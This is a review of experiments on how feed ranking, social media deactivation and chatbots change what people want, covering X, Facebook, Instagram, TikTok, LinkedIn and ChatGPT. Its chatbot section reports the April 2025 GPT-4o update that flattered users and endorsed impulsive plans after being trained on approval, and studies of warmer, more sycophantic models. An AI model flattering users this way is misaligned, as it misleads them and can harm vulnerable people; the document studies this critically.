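About 18% of people who completed the first survey did not complete the second. Dropout was slightly higher among people asked to change feeds (22.7%) than among those who kept the same feed (20.9%). These two reported rates imply a higher overall rate than the paper's participant counts do. To estimate how much selective dropout could have changed the results, the researchers calculated Lee bounds, which remove the highest or lowest answers from the group with less dropout. They conclude that dropout does not explain their findings.

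There is less evidence for the mechanism than on attitudes. Usable data on follows cover only 2,387 people, because sharing an account name was voluntary and unpaid. Of these, 556 had started on the chronological feed, so the result on conservative activists depends on two groups of fewer than 300 people each. Calculated as before, the effects of switching on and off add up to about 0.18 standard deviations for that measure, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.33.

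Only 599 people ran the extension at the end. If about 24% of them had started on the chronological feed, as in the full sample, the comparison of what people saw after switching the ranked feed on includes around 145 people. The interval around the 9.0-point estimate is therefore wide, and an increase of 3 points would also fit the data. Gauthier and colleagues call their evidence on feed content suggestive and advise caution because of the small sample.

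### How the result fits other evidence

No formal published critique or replication of the experiment seems to have appeared so far. The outside experts quoted by Science Media Centre Spain consider it rigorous, but they warn against assuming that the effect would point the same way in other countries or on other platforms. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, thinks the rightward shift was a by-product of ranking by engagement at a time when the most engaging political posts happened to be conservative. Zhuravskaya says the experiment cannot distinguish this explanation from a deliberate preference by X's owner.

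In Straight Arrow News' *Social media like X changes your politics*, Theo Serlin of King's College London separately reports that people who had used Twitter before Musk bought it became more conservative relative to people who had not. The shift is in the same direction, but Serlin did not study the algorithm, and changes in who was posting could have had the same effect.

Another experiment on X produced symmetrical effects. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) moved posts expressing hostility to political opponents or to democratic norms up or down within people's ranked feeds. Seeing fewer of these posts lowered anger by about 5 points, and seeing more raised it by about 5. Neither effect was detectable after the experiment. Mood seems to depend on what people are currently seeing, whereas an account that someone has followed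 stays in the feed. But the two experiments measured different things, so they do not prove that following accounts explains the difference in results.

Simulations can also estimate effects on a whole network. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) fitted a model to Italian Twitter data from 2018 to 2022 and simulated moving users to a chronological feed. Retweeting fell slightly, users spread their attention over more politicians and news outlets, and the audiences of those accounts overlapped more. This suggests that switching ranking off could change a public debate even if no individual's opinions changed. But in the model, users cannot retweet an account they did not retweet the month before, so it leaves out the new connections that Gauthier and colleagues consider central. It also cannot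 show how long the accounts that users followed because of ranking would keep influencing what they read.

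## Paying people to stop using social media

In autumn 2018, researchers randomly assigned 580 Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks in return for money. Afterwards, these users spent less time on Facebook than the control group and asked for less money to give it up again. Later experiments traced part of the demand for social media to habit, weak self-control and the fear of being left out. These experiments removed a whole platform or cut the time people spent on it, whereas the experiments on Meta's platforms and X changed only the feed.

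### How a payment measures a preference

Economists often measure how much people want a free service by finding the smallest payment they would accept to go without it, called their willingness to accept. The study of Facebook users without ads used a single offer per person. *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025) instead uses a list of offers of up to $100 for deactivating Instagram for a month, and respondents accept or refuse each one. The researchers then choose 1 respondent in 100, pick an offer from that person's list at random, and carry out the choice the person made.

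This method gives people no reason to misstate how much they would need to be paid, because their answer decides only whether they take an offer, not how large it is. Suppose someone would leave Instagram for $60 or more. If they say they need $90, they may miss an $80 offer that they would have been glad to take. If they say $30 is enough, they may have to leave for $40.

The price a person would accept to give up Instagram for a month reflects what they want now, with their current habits, their guess at what that month would be like, and friends who still use it.

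### Four weeks without Facebook

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2018 withdrawal experiment that compared 580 people who deactivated Facebook before the American midterm elections with 1,081 who kept it. Deactivation freed about an hour a day. Those who deactivated spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family, and less time online overall, including on other social media. They knew less about the news and were less politically polarised. Their wellbeing improved slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations.

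After the four weeks, both groups could use Facebook freely, but the group that had taken a break used it much less than the control group and placed a lower value on it. So some of people's earlier demand for Facebook depended on recent use.

The break may have weakened a habit, or people may have found life without Facebook better than they expected. Either way, the price they named beforehand was a poor guide to what Facebook was worth to them, and Allcott and colleagues suggest that standard measures may overstate its benefits. But the later price isn't necessarily right either, because Facebook may have been slightly worse when they returned. Friends may have stopped tagging them while they were away, or the feed may have become less relevant with a month's data missing.

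*The Production and Consumption of Social Media* (2021) offers another reason why people use social media even though it seems to make them less happy. People enjoy getting attention for their own posts, and they have to read other people's posts to get it. If so, they do some of that reading to get attention rather than because they want to read the posts. A happiness index also leaves out other things people value. For example, those who left Facebook became less informed about the news, which some may have considered a loss.

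### A temporary bonus and a self-set limit

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) measured habit formation, where using an app today increases the wish to use it later, separately from lack of self-control, where people use an app more than they would have chosen in advance. It separated the two because someone may have a habit of using an app every day and be content with it.

The researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and ran the experiment from March to July 2020. An app recorded the time participants spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers offered a random quarter of participants a bonus of $50 for each hour by which they reduced their average daily use of these six over three weeks, which works out at $2.50 per hour not spent on them. The researchers announced the bonus three weeks before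 it took effect.

| Period of three weeks | Effect of the bonus on daily use |
|---|---|
| Bonus announced but not yet available | −5 minutes |
| Bonus available | −56 minutes |
| First period after the bonus | −19 minutes |
| Second period after the bonus | −12 minutes |

The last two rows are a post-period comparison, and the remaining differences of 19 and 12 minutes are the evidence for habit formation.

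The researchers also let a random 60% of participants, chosen independently of the bonus, set daily time limits for each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and most participants could not override a limit immediately. No one paid them to set limits. Someone who always uses an app as much as they planned has little reason to set one, so doing so suggests that a person expects to lack self-control.

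The limits reduced use of the six apps by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%, although about half of that time went to other apps. In the last three weeks, 78% of the group still had limits that would have restricted their original use. On average, participants gave up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks.

### From 22 minutes to 31%

The researchers' model combines the two forces. In its simpler version, daily use in period t is

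x<sub>t</sub> = (v + h·s<sub>t</sub> + γ − p<sub>t</sub>) ÷ b

where v covers a person's ordinary reasons for using the apps, s<sub>t</sub> is the habit built up from past use, and h is the strength of its effect. Temptation, γ, is the extra pull that people feel in the moment but would not count when planning ahead. The price of an hour is p<sub>t</sub>, and b measures how quickly the value of another hour falls as use rises. Habit changes according to

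s<sub>t+1</sub> = ρ(s<sub>t</sub> + x<sub>t</sub>)

where ρ is the share of habit that carries over to the next period.

The bonus in effect charged people $2.50 for each hour of use, and it cut use by 56 minutes, or about 0.93 hours. So b is 2.50 ÷ 0.93, or about 2.68. The limits cut use by 24.3 minutes, or about 0.405 hours, in their first three weeks. If the limits removed all temptation, γ is 2.68 × 0.405, or about $1.09 an hour, which is the charge that would have brought people's use down to what they would have chosen in advance.

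Habit makes the long-run effect larger. The way the bonus effect faded implies that one extra minute a day for three weeks leads to 0.34 extra minutes a day in the next three weeks, 0.10 in the three weeks after that, and so on, adding up to about 0.49. If temptation is permanent, those extra minutes strengthen the habit in turn. Each minute caused directly by temptation then becomes

1 + 0.49 + 0.49² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.49) ≈ 1.96 minutes

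Participants spent 153 minutes a day on the six apps at the start. Allcott and colleagues attribute 31% of that time, or about 48 minutes (24.3 × 1.96), to self-control problems.

About half of those 48 minutes come from the model rather than from observation. The effect of the limits should have grown as people's habits weakened, but it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes in the final week. The researchers suggest that people may have become less motivated, or that habits respond differently to limits than to payments. The 16% reduction is therefore much better established than the 31% estimate. The true share could still be higher than either, because the limits probably did not remove all temptation, and most of the researchers' alternative assumptions give larger estimates.

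Individual participants also differed widely from the average. By the researchers' estimate, removing temptation would reduce use by less than 10 minutes a day for 26% of participants and by more than 100 minutes for 13%. Before the experiment, 42% said they used their phones the right amount.

The calculation also treats the plan a person makes in advance as their real preference. That is reasonable for someone who keeps setting limits and pays to keep them. But people can plan badly, for instance by forgetting how much they enjoy an evening of videos. Habit is also not the only explanation for the bonus's lasting effect. Allcott and colleagues note that people may have learned something while using the apps less, or neglected their online connections. YouTube and the other apps also had less recent data about them, so system learning may explain some of the effect.

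Participants predicted quite accurately that the bonus would have a lasting effect, yet they barely cut back in the three weeks before it began, when doing so would have made the bonus easier to earn. They seem to have understood that their social media use was habit-forming but not to have considered this when deciding how much to use it.

### Paying for everyone to leave

People may also demand a high payment to quit a platform on their own because everyone they know is staying. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) tested this with US college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. Their policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), reports results from more than 1,000 students. The table shows the average value that current users put on four weeks' access to each platform.

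| If the student leaves, what other participants at the university do | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| They keep using it | $55 | $47 |
| The researchers ask them to leave too, and some presumably do | $39 | $37 |
| They all leave at the same time as the student | −$24 | −$6 |

In the first row, the average TikTok user wants $55 to leave alone. In the last, the same user would pay $24 for everyone taking part to leave, themselves included. To see how both can be true, let W(own, others) be a student's wellbeing in dollars:

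W(use, use) − W(leave, use) = 55

W(use, use) − W(leave, leave) = −24

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

W(leave, leave) − W(leave, use) = 55 + 24 = 79

Leaving TikTok is therefore worth $79 more to the average user if everyone else leaves too than if they leave alone. The individual price of $55 measures how much users prefer having TikTok to being one of the few people without it, which is worse because other people use it. Adding up such prices across all users would suggest that TikTok benefits them greatly, even if most would prefer that nobody on campus had it.

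Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. Among users who wished they could deactivate a platform for their whole network, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. Among non-users, 83% would pay something to remove TikTok from campus for four weeks, and 56% would pay to remove Instagram.

Students' valuations varied more than the averages suggest. Only 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on it, but the average is below zero because some students would have paid a good deal to remove it. For TikTok, 60% of users put a negative value on access, but only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without it. The two questions differ, since someone might welcome a month's break on campus without wanting TikTok to disappear for good. Some students may also have been paying for what they thought would help others.

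Social pressure can create demand for a platform without changing what its users like. A student who joins Instagram to avoid missing invitations may like its videos no more than before. If the student's friends left, the student's use might fall quickly, whereas use driven by habit would take time to fade.

### Volunteers, short breaks and pleasing the researchers

People who agree to such experiments may be unusually keen to cut down. In *Digital Addiction*, more than 3.2 million people saw the recruitment advertisement and only 26,101 clicked on it. But the researchers deliberately did not mention phones or social media in the advertisement, and weighting the participants to resemble American adults on measured traits raised the estimated effect of self-control problems.

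Relying on volunteers is a more serious problem when a study has no randomised control group. *Social media detox and youth mental health* followed 373 young adults, of whom 295 chose to take a one-week break. Their anxiety symptoms fell by 16.1% and their depression symptoms by 24.8% (about 0.4 standard deviations each). The Star's *Study finds mental health benefit to one-week social media break* (2025), apparently about the same study, reports that psychologists criticised the design for allowing bias. People who choose a break may expect to feel better, or may choose it during a bad week that would have passed anyway.

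Randomised experiments have found much smaller effects. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink, 2025) reports two experiments from before the 2020 American election. They compared people who deactivated an account for six weeks with people who did so for only the first of those weeks. The longer deactivation improved emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram.

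These experiments also partly answer the objection that four weeks is too short, since two more weeks did not reveal a much larger benefit. But the control groups had a week off too, so the comparison would not show any lasting benefit from that first week. A six-week break also doesn't show what happens after a year. *Digital Addiction* says that people might eventually find more peace of mind, or might come to regret losing contact with friends.

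Participants also know what they have given up and may tell researchers what they think the researchers want to hear. This is a fair objection to the wellbeing results, which are self-reported. It is less convincing for recorded phone use, especially since participants in *Digital Addiction* kept their limits for weeks after the last survey. Participants who said they wanted limits were also willing to give up money for them.

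Giving the control group a short break makes the groups' experiences more alike, which may reduce this problem. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) applies the deactivation method to AI. The study paid the treatment group $80 to go without AI and the control group $5.71, which correspond to two weeks and one day at the study's rate of $40 a week. The target of 625 participants was enough to detect an effect size of 0.3 or more, but probably too few to detect an effect as small as those in the Facebook and Instagram experiments.

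### Trials with teenagers

*Disrupting Digital Habits Among Danish Adolescence* tested a brief decision point that appeared when teenagers tried to open a social media app. It could cut their daily use by more than a third. They tried to open the apps less often, gave up more of their attempts, and had fewer but longer sessions. They reported no decline in wellbeing or how connected they felt. Someone stopped by such a small interruption probably did not want to use the app very much at that moment, and habit is a likely reason they tried to open it.

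Other trials ask friends to cut down together, which should reduce the fear of missing out. ISRCTN's *NOMO app and teenage social media use* describes one in England and Wales that randomised whole schools. From November 2025 to February 2026, pupils in some schools could use an app that rewarded them for spending less time on social media, with support from their peers, while pupils in the other schools had to wait for it. ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial* describes a trial in Bradford schools that will measure anxiety in pupils aged 12 to 15. It received ethics approval in May 2026. Neither trial seems to have published results yet. *Innovations in Practice* reports a pilot of a 21-day break from smartphones and social media, but it had only 82 participants and mainly tested whether teenagers would find such a break acceptable.

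Australia's minimum-age law affects a whole age group at once, so teenagers' friends should lose access at the same time. *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to adolescents' use, but the study was observational, with no randomly chosen group exempt from the law. The British government commissioned interviews with 13- to 17-year-olds who had tried restrictions such as a limit of 15 minutes a day. The interviews, reported in DSIT's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026), can show how the teenagers experienced the restrictions, but not how much the restrictions changed what they wanted.

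Researchers could measure that directly in the school trials by asking pupils, before and after, how much they would need to be paid to leave a platform on their own, and how much they would pay or need to be paid for their whole year group to leave. If the first amount fell but the second did not, that would suggest that cutting down together had made the platform easier to be without, without changing pupils' opinion of it.

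### What deactivation cannot separate

Someone who deactivates Facebook loses the ranked feed along with friends' posts, groups, event invitations, notifications and ads. According to *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (2020), most users have narrower aims than leaving, such as scrolling through the news feed less while still posting in a university group.

The difference also matters in law. According to The Hamilton Project (2026), the March 2026 decision in K.G.M. v. Meta held Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms. *Digital Addiction* is good evidence that habit and weak self-control increase use, but it did not vary the apps' design, so it cannot show whether ranking, endless scrolling or friends' messages were responsible. Participants wanted to use Facebook 22% less on average and did not want to change their use of maps, but this comparison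 doesn't isolate the effect of ranking because the two apps differ in many other ways.

To test whether ranking strengthens the habit of using social media, a platform could randomly give new users a ranked or a chronological feed, then offer a random half of each group the same temporary bonus for using it less. Suppose the bonus cuts use by an hour a day in both groups. If use is still 20 minutes lower a month later in the ranked group, but only 5 minutes lower in the chronological group, ranking has probably strengthened the habit. The platform would need to freeze personalisation during the bonus so that changes in what the system learns about users don't affect the comparison.

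## Chatbots tuned on user approval

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users in an A/B test had liked the new version, but it flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update because of this sycophancy on 28 April, three days after completing the release.

A company that trains a chatbot on people's reactions has the same problem as one that trains a recommender on clicks. People can react only to what the chatbot writes, and months of agreeable answers may change what they want from it.

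### How the update came to flatter people

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company adjusts its models. The model writes answers to a prompt, and OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and liked by users. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

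Adding a signal can reduce the influence of existing signals. In an invented example, a frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9.

| Weight on main signal and on approval | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 50% and 50% | 6.5 | 7.5 |

With the second set of weights, training favours flattery even though the main signal still scores the frank answer higher. Similarly, OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the flattery worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

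### What the tests showed

Before the release, OpenAI ran the model through sets of test questions, asked experts to try it, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test. The A/B test recorded thumbs up and down, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use, and the results looked good.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, add that several candidate versions reached this stage. Four employees told them that users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. By then, the return rate had become an important measure at the company. Neither account includes the size of the differences between versions.

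The accounts differ on what the expert testers said. OpenAI says some felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found that HH went too far in prolonging conversations and validating users, and created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. On either account, OpenAI had some warning but released the model because the users who tried it had liked it. Its launch process had no specific test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

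### Why a test of approval missed the fault

The A/B test partly measured the kind of approval that OpenAI had trained the model to win, so a good result showed that the training had worked, but not that the answers deserved the approval.

OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and given too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. That is plausible, since a compliment may please someone on the first day and irritate them by the third week. But users began complaining about HH immediately, so the length of the test cannot be the whole explanation.

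The people who complained were also OpenAI's most vocal users, not a random sample. The average user may still have liked HH. If so, the A/B test measured average approval correctly, and the model might also have passed a longer test with the same measures. The mistake would then have been to treat approval as sufficient.

Averages also hide rare harms. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A test on 10,000 typical users would include about seven such people, too few to affect the result even if flattery harmed all of them.

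Return visits are just as hard to interpret. An OpenAI spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these visits show ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. Users may also return out of habit, or because they have become attached to a chatbot that praises them.

A test can also miss flattery already present in the version used for comparison. After withdrawing HH, OpenAI returned to a version from late March, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. If OpenAI tested HH against that version, the test could detect only the latest increase in flattery. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and a series of small increases could pass such a test one at a time.

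OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let personality problems block a release even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give testers' impressions more weight, improve its A/B tests, let some users opt in to trying models early, and give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. These changes would probably have prevented HH's release, but they would not show whether ChatGPT changes what people want, because early testers choose to take part and OpenAI mentions no long-term holdout in either of its accounts.

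Return visits also remained a target. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, a less validating model that some users found cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### Four weeks with a warmer or colder chatbot

Psychologists distinguish liking something (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the urge to seek it out or continue). The two usually go together, but someone can want a thing more while enjoying it less. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether this happens with chatbots that behave like friends.

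They used Llama-3.1-70B, a model from Meta, and altered its behaviour with a steering vector, a list of numbers v added to the model's internal activations as it processes text:

new activations = old activations + λv

The setting λ was −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. Positive values made the model warmer and more personal, with jokes, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience, while negative values made it formal and distant. Participants could not easily talk the model out of its assigned style, as they might have if the researchers had set it with written instructions. The model also became more sycophantic as λ increased, with its score on a benchmark rising from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than participants experienced.

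The main experiment enrolled 2,028 British adults, of whom 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 finished. Participants talked to their assigned model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or government policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Each of the five λ settings had about 400 people. Another 1,506 people had a single session, and about 87% of them answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

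The table compares everyone who had a positive λ with everyone who had a negative one, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Average difference (warm minus cold) | Change over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | 7.4 | Difference fell from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | 0.2, not significant | No clear change |
| Feeling understood by it | 10.3 | Fell in all groups, faster with warmer models |
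| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 | Rose in all groups, faster with warmer models |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 | Compared at the end, adjusting for earlier answers |

A test based on the first conversation would have overstated the warm models' advantage at the end of the month almost threefold. Ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from higher ratings of the cold models. The warm models were still ahead after 20 sessions. If both trends had continued in a straight line, which nobody tested, the ratings would have met after a little over six weeks.

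The evidence that wanting grew is weaker. Participants' sadness about the conversations ending rose mainly in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access, and the extra rise with warmer models was only just statistically significant (P = 0.045). The experiment also could not show whether participants would have returned unprompted, because they were paid £12 an hour plus bonuses for taking part.

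Kirk and colleagues included one test of behaviour. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either finish immediately or spend extra time saying goodbye to the model. In all, 44% said goodbye. The rate was highest with a moderately warm model, but the warm and cold groups did not differ significantly overall. People were about twice as likely to say goodbye after the month-long study as after the single-session study, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two studies.

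The researchers also classified each person by whether their liking and their sadness rose or fell. Liking fell while sadness rose for 23%, which they call a signal of dependency. They estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 given a warm model instead of a cold one. Because the classification counts a very slight change the same as a large one, the 23% is not an estimate of how many people became dependent.

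The intention to seek AI companionship is the best evidence here of an algorithm-induced preference, because the question concerned AI in general and participants were assigned to groups at random. People who had only one session showed no significant difference between warm and cold models a month later, which suggests that repeated use matters. But the four-week group answered on the last day of treatment, so the effect may have faded soon afterwards. Some of the 5.8 points may also come from cold models reducing people's intention to seek AI companionship, since this comparison leaves out the unsteered model.

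### What a holdout would need

A company could randomly assign new users to either its current chatbot or a fixed earlier model for six months, then move everyone to the same model. This would be a post-period comparison, like Google's test of what people learn from ads. Suppose both groups then choose between unlabelled answers to the same questions, and the current chatbot's group picks the flattering answer 58% of the time, against 50% for the holdout group, which used the earlier model. The 8-point difference would be the preference for flattery that the current chatbot induced, relative to the earlier model.

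The earlier model would have to stay fixed in every respect, including the hidden instructions that the company gives it. OpenAI used such instructions to reduce HH's flattery on the Sunday before it withdrew the model. The company would also need to choose a version from before the updates under study, since the March version of GPT-4o was already sycophantic. Keeping the model fixed would also prevent other users' ratings from altering it through shared training. But its information would become outdated and it would lack later safety improvements.

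People who choose to keep using an old model are not a substitute for a randomised holdout. Fortune (2026) reports that 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o every day shortly before its planned retirement on 13 February 2026. Because these users chose to keep it, they probably differed from other users to begin with.

Memory would have to be off for both groups during the final comparison, so that the system's learning is not mistaken for a change in the users. To measure the effect of memory itself, the company could add a group that used the current chatbot without memory or personalisation for the whole six months. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, memory had no significant effect on how much people liked the model, but four weeks of short conversations may be too little to show the effect of years of stored conversations.

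Even without memory, users of the same model get different answers because they ask in different ways. Someone accustomed to praise may ask "Isn't this a great plan?" where another person asks what is wrong with it, and the first will probably get more agreement. Fixed questions with prepared answers avoid this, while free conversations would show how users' way of asking affects the answers they receive.

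The company should record ratings and unprompted returns separately, to distinguish liking from wanting. It could also ask people weeks later whether they were glad they had followed the advice. It should keep measuring for some weeks after the switch, because people who have just lost a familiar chatbot may be upset for a while. Some users said it felt like losing a friend when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o.

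### Experiments published in 2026

No experiment published in 2026 seems to combine using a fixed model, keeping no memory and returning all users to the same model. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with the first two. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or belonged to a control group with no assigned chatbot. All three chatbots used the same version of GPT-4o and kept no memory between conversations.

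The researchers asked people how inclined they were to seek advice from the chatbot and from friends and family. People favoured friends and family, but users of the sycophantic chatbot did so by 0.37 points less on a seven-point scale than users of the neutral one. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also less satisfied with their social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent no less time with other people.

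The weekly question about advice referred to the participant's own chatbot, so people may have just preferred the sycophantic chatbot to the neutral one, without any change in what they wanted from AI or from friends. The difference appeared early and persisted, which fits an immediate reaction to the chatbot at least as well as a taste that builds up over time. A final week in which everyone used the neutral chatbot would have helped distinguish these explanations.

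This experiment also complicates Kirk and colleagues' account of liking and wanting. People felt slightly more understood by the sycophantic chatbot as the weeks passed, but in the British experiment that feeling declined. The two experiments used different models, topics and questions, so it is unclear which result is more typical.

In a separate study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% preferred to continue with the sycophantic one. Some participants may have acquired this preference from chatbots they already used, and one short session cannot show how many.

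*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring an induced preference. In two of the experiments, people said whether they wanted to discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for five minutes. Talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it in future, even if they had originally wanted a human. But many may have discovered that it was better than they expected, and an intention stated after five minutes does not show what they would do later.

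Shi and colleagues also report a 28-day study with OpenAI, in which 981 people had daily conversations with an AI. Preferences moved towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations became personal. All the participants used AI, so the study had no untreated group. The data apparently come from a study that OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began in autumn 2024.

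Longer studies have other gaps. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) surveyed 114 people a year after a five-week experiment in which some had been assigned to discuss social and emotional matters with a chatbot for at least 10 minutes a day and others had used AI as usual. The follow-up could have shown whether the assigned use had a lasting effect, but it mainly examined which motives predict problematic use, and people had used whatever AI they liked in between. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, for about a year. It did not randomise their use, and only 439 of the original 1,182 returned.

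*Directional AI Advice* (2026), a healthcare trial, followed patients after the treatment ended. It randomly assigned two-thirds of its 179 doctors to a group in which some of their patients received a chatbot. Comparing patients without the chatbot across the two groups of doctors would show whether its use by some patients affected others who shared their doctor. The follow-up measured visits, prescriptions and other clinical practice, so it does not show whether patients had come to want different advice.

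## Experiments on Facebook and LinkedIn users who were not asked

The people in the month-long chatbot experiments and those whom researchers paid to leave Facebook had all agreed to take part. A company doesn't need volunteers, because it can change its service for randomly chosen users without telling them. Facebook changed the emotional tone of people's feeds this way, and LinkedIn changed its suggestions of people to connect with. Critics of a third study, Meta's Project Mercury, complain that the company kept the results to itself.

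### Fewer happy posts for a week

For a week in January 2012, Facebook left some emotional posts out of the feeds of randomly chosen users who read the site in English. In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) tested whether people's own posts would take on the mood of what they read. When they designed the study, Kramer worked at Facebook and the other two at Cornell University.

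The study covered 689,003 people in two parallel experiments, one reducing positive posts and the other negative ones. Software classified a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from the relevant list. Each time a user loaded the feed, every post of the targeted kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user's account number. An omitted post stayed on the friend's own page and could appear the next time the feed loaded.

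Each experiment needed its own control group, because 46.8% of posts contained a positive word and 22.4% contained a negative one. A user who lost 10% of positive posts lost 4.68% of the feed, so a comparable control user lost 4.68% of posts chosen at random. The groups' feeds therefore had the same length but different emotional content. The table shows the effect on the words people wrote, in percentage points.

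| What Facebook reduced | Positive words | Negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive posts | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Negative posts | +0.06 | −0.07 |

These effects are tiny. The average participant wrote fewer than 200 words that week, so a drop of 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, means one fewer positive word in more than five weeks of posting. The two largest effects were 0.02 standard deviations. The paper reports 0.001 for the rise in negative words, but its test statistic implies about 0.01, so the published figure is probably an error. People who saw fewer positive posts also wrote 3.3% fewer words overall.

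Kramer and colleagues conclude from counts of words in users' posts that emotions spread through the network, but someone who feels no worse may still hold back good news when friends seem gloomy. They also didn't compare the groups after the experiment ended, so we can learn little from it about lasting preferences.

### What the terms of service covered

Kramer and colleagues wrote that all users gave informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy before opening an account. They wrote this straight after explaining that software analysed the posts, so no researcher read them. That is a good answer to concerns about privacy, but letting a company analyse your posts is different from letting it hide your friends' posts to see how you react. Kashmir Hill reported in Forbes in 2014 that the policy did not mention research until four months after the experiment.

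Verma (2014), the editor of the journal *PNAS*, responded to the criticism in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. Cornell's ethics board had decided that the project fell outside its programme because Facebook conducted the experiment for internal purposes. As a private company, Facebook did not have to follow the Common Rule, the main US regulations on research with human subjects, which treat consent and a chance to opt out as best practice in most cases. Verma defended the decision to publish but was concerned that Facebook's data collection might not have been fully consistent with those principles.

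On this account, nobody broke a rule, but no university board assessed Facebook's planned changes to people's feeds. The claim that the experiment was internal is also questionable, since the paper credits all three researchers with designing it.

Kramer and colleagues themselves argue that small effects matter at Facebook's scale, where they would amount to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. This weakens the defence that such small effects can hardly have hurt anyone. An average also cannot show what happened to a user who was already depressed, and who might have declined to take part if Facebook had asked.

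### LinkedIn's suggested contacts

LinkedIn recommends new contacts under the heading "People You May Know". Rajkumar, Saint-Jacques and colleagues (2022) analysed several experiments on these recommendations in *A causal test of the strength of weak ties*. The experiments covered more than 20 million people over five years, during which users formed 2 billion connections and 600,000 jobs were created.

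The researchers were testing an old sociological theory that acquaintances are more useful than close friends for finding work because they hear about different openings. LinkedIn randomly varied how many close and distant contacts it suggested, judging closeness by the share of connections two people had in common, as Scientific American's *A Massive LinkedIn Study Reveals Who Actually Helps You Get That Job* explains. Users still decided whom to connect with, so the experiment was an encouragement design, like a random prompt to opt out of a ranked feed.

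According to Science News' *Looking for a job?*, the researchers counted a connection as having led to a job only if the two people had been connected for at least a year, and one had worked at the company for at least a year, before the other joined it. This helped exclude people who had ended up at the same company by chance.

Overall, weak ties led to more job changes than strong ones, but strong ties worked better in less digital industries. When tie strength was measured by shared connections, moderately weak ties helped most.

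The finding also prompted a complaint because the suggestions affected people's careers. In Natasha Singer's 2022 New York Times article, *LinkedIn Ran Social Experiments on 20 Million Users Over Five Years*, Michael Zimmer of Marquette University said the findings suggested that some users had had better access to job opportunities than others. LinkedIn replied that it had acted consistently with its user agreement and privacy policy. But users who did not know about the experiment could not have made up for poorer suggestions by looking harder elsewhere.

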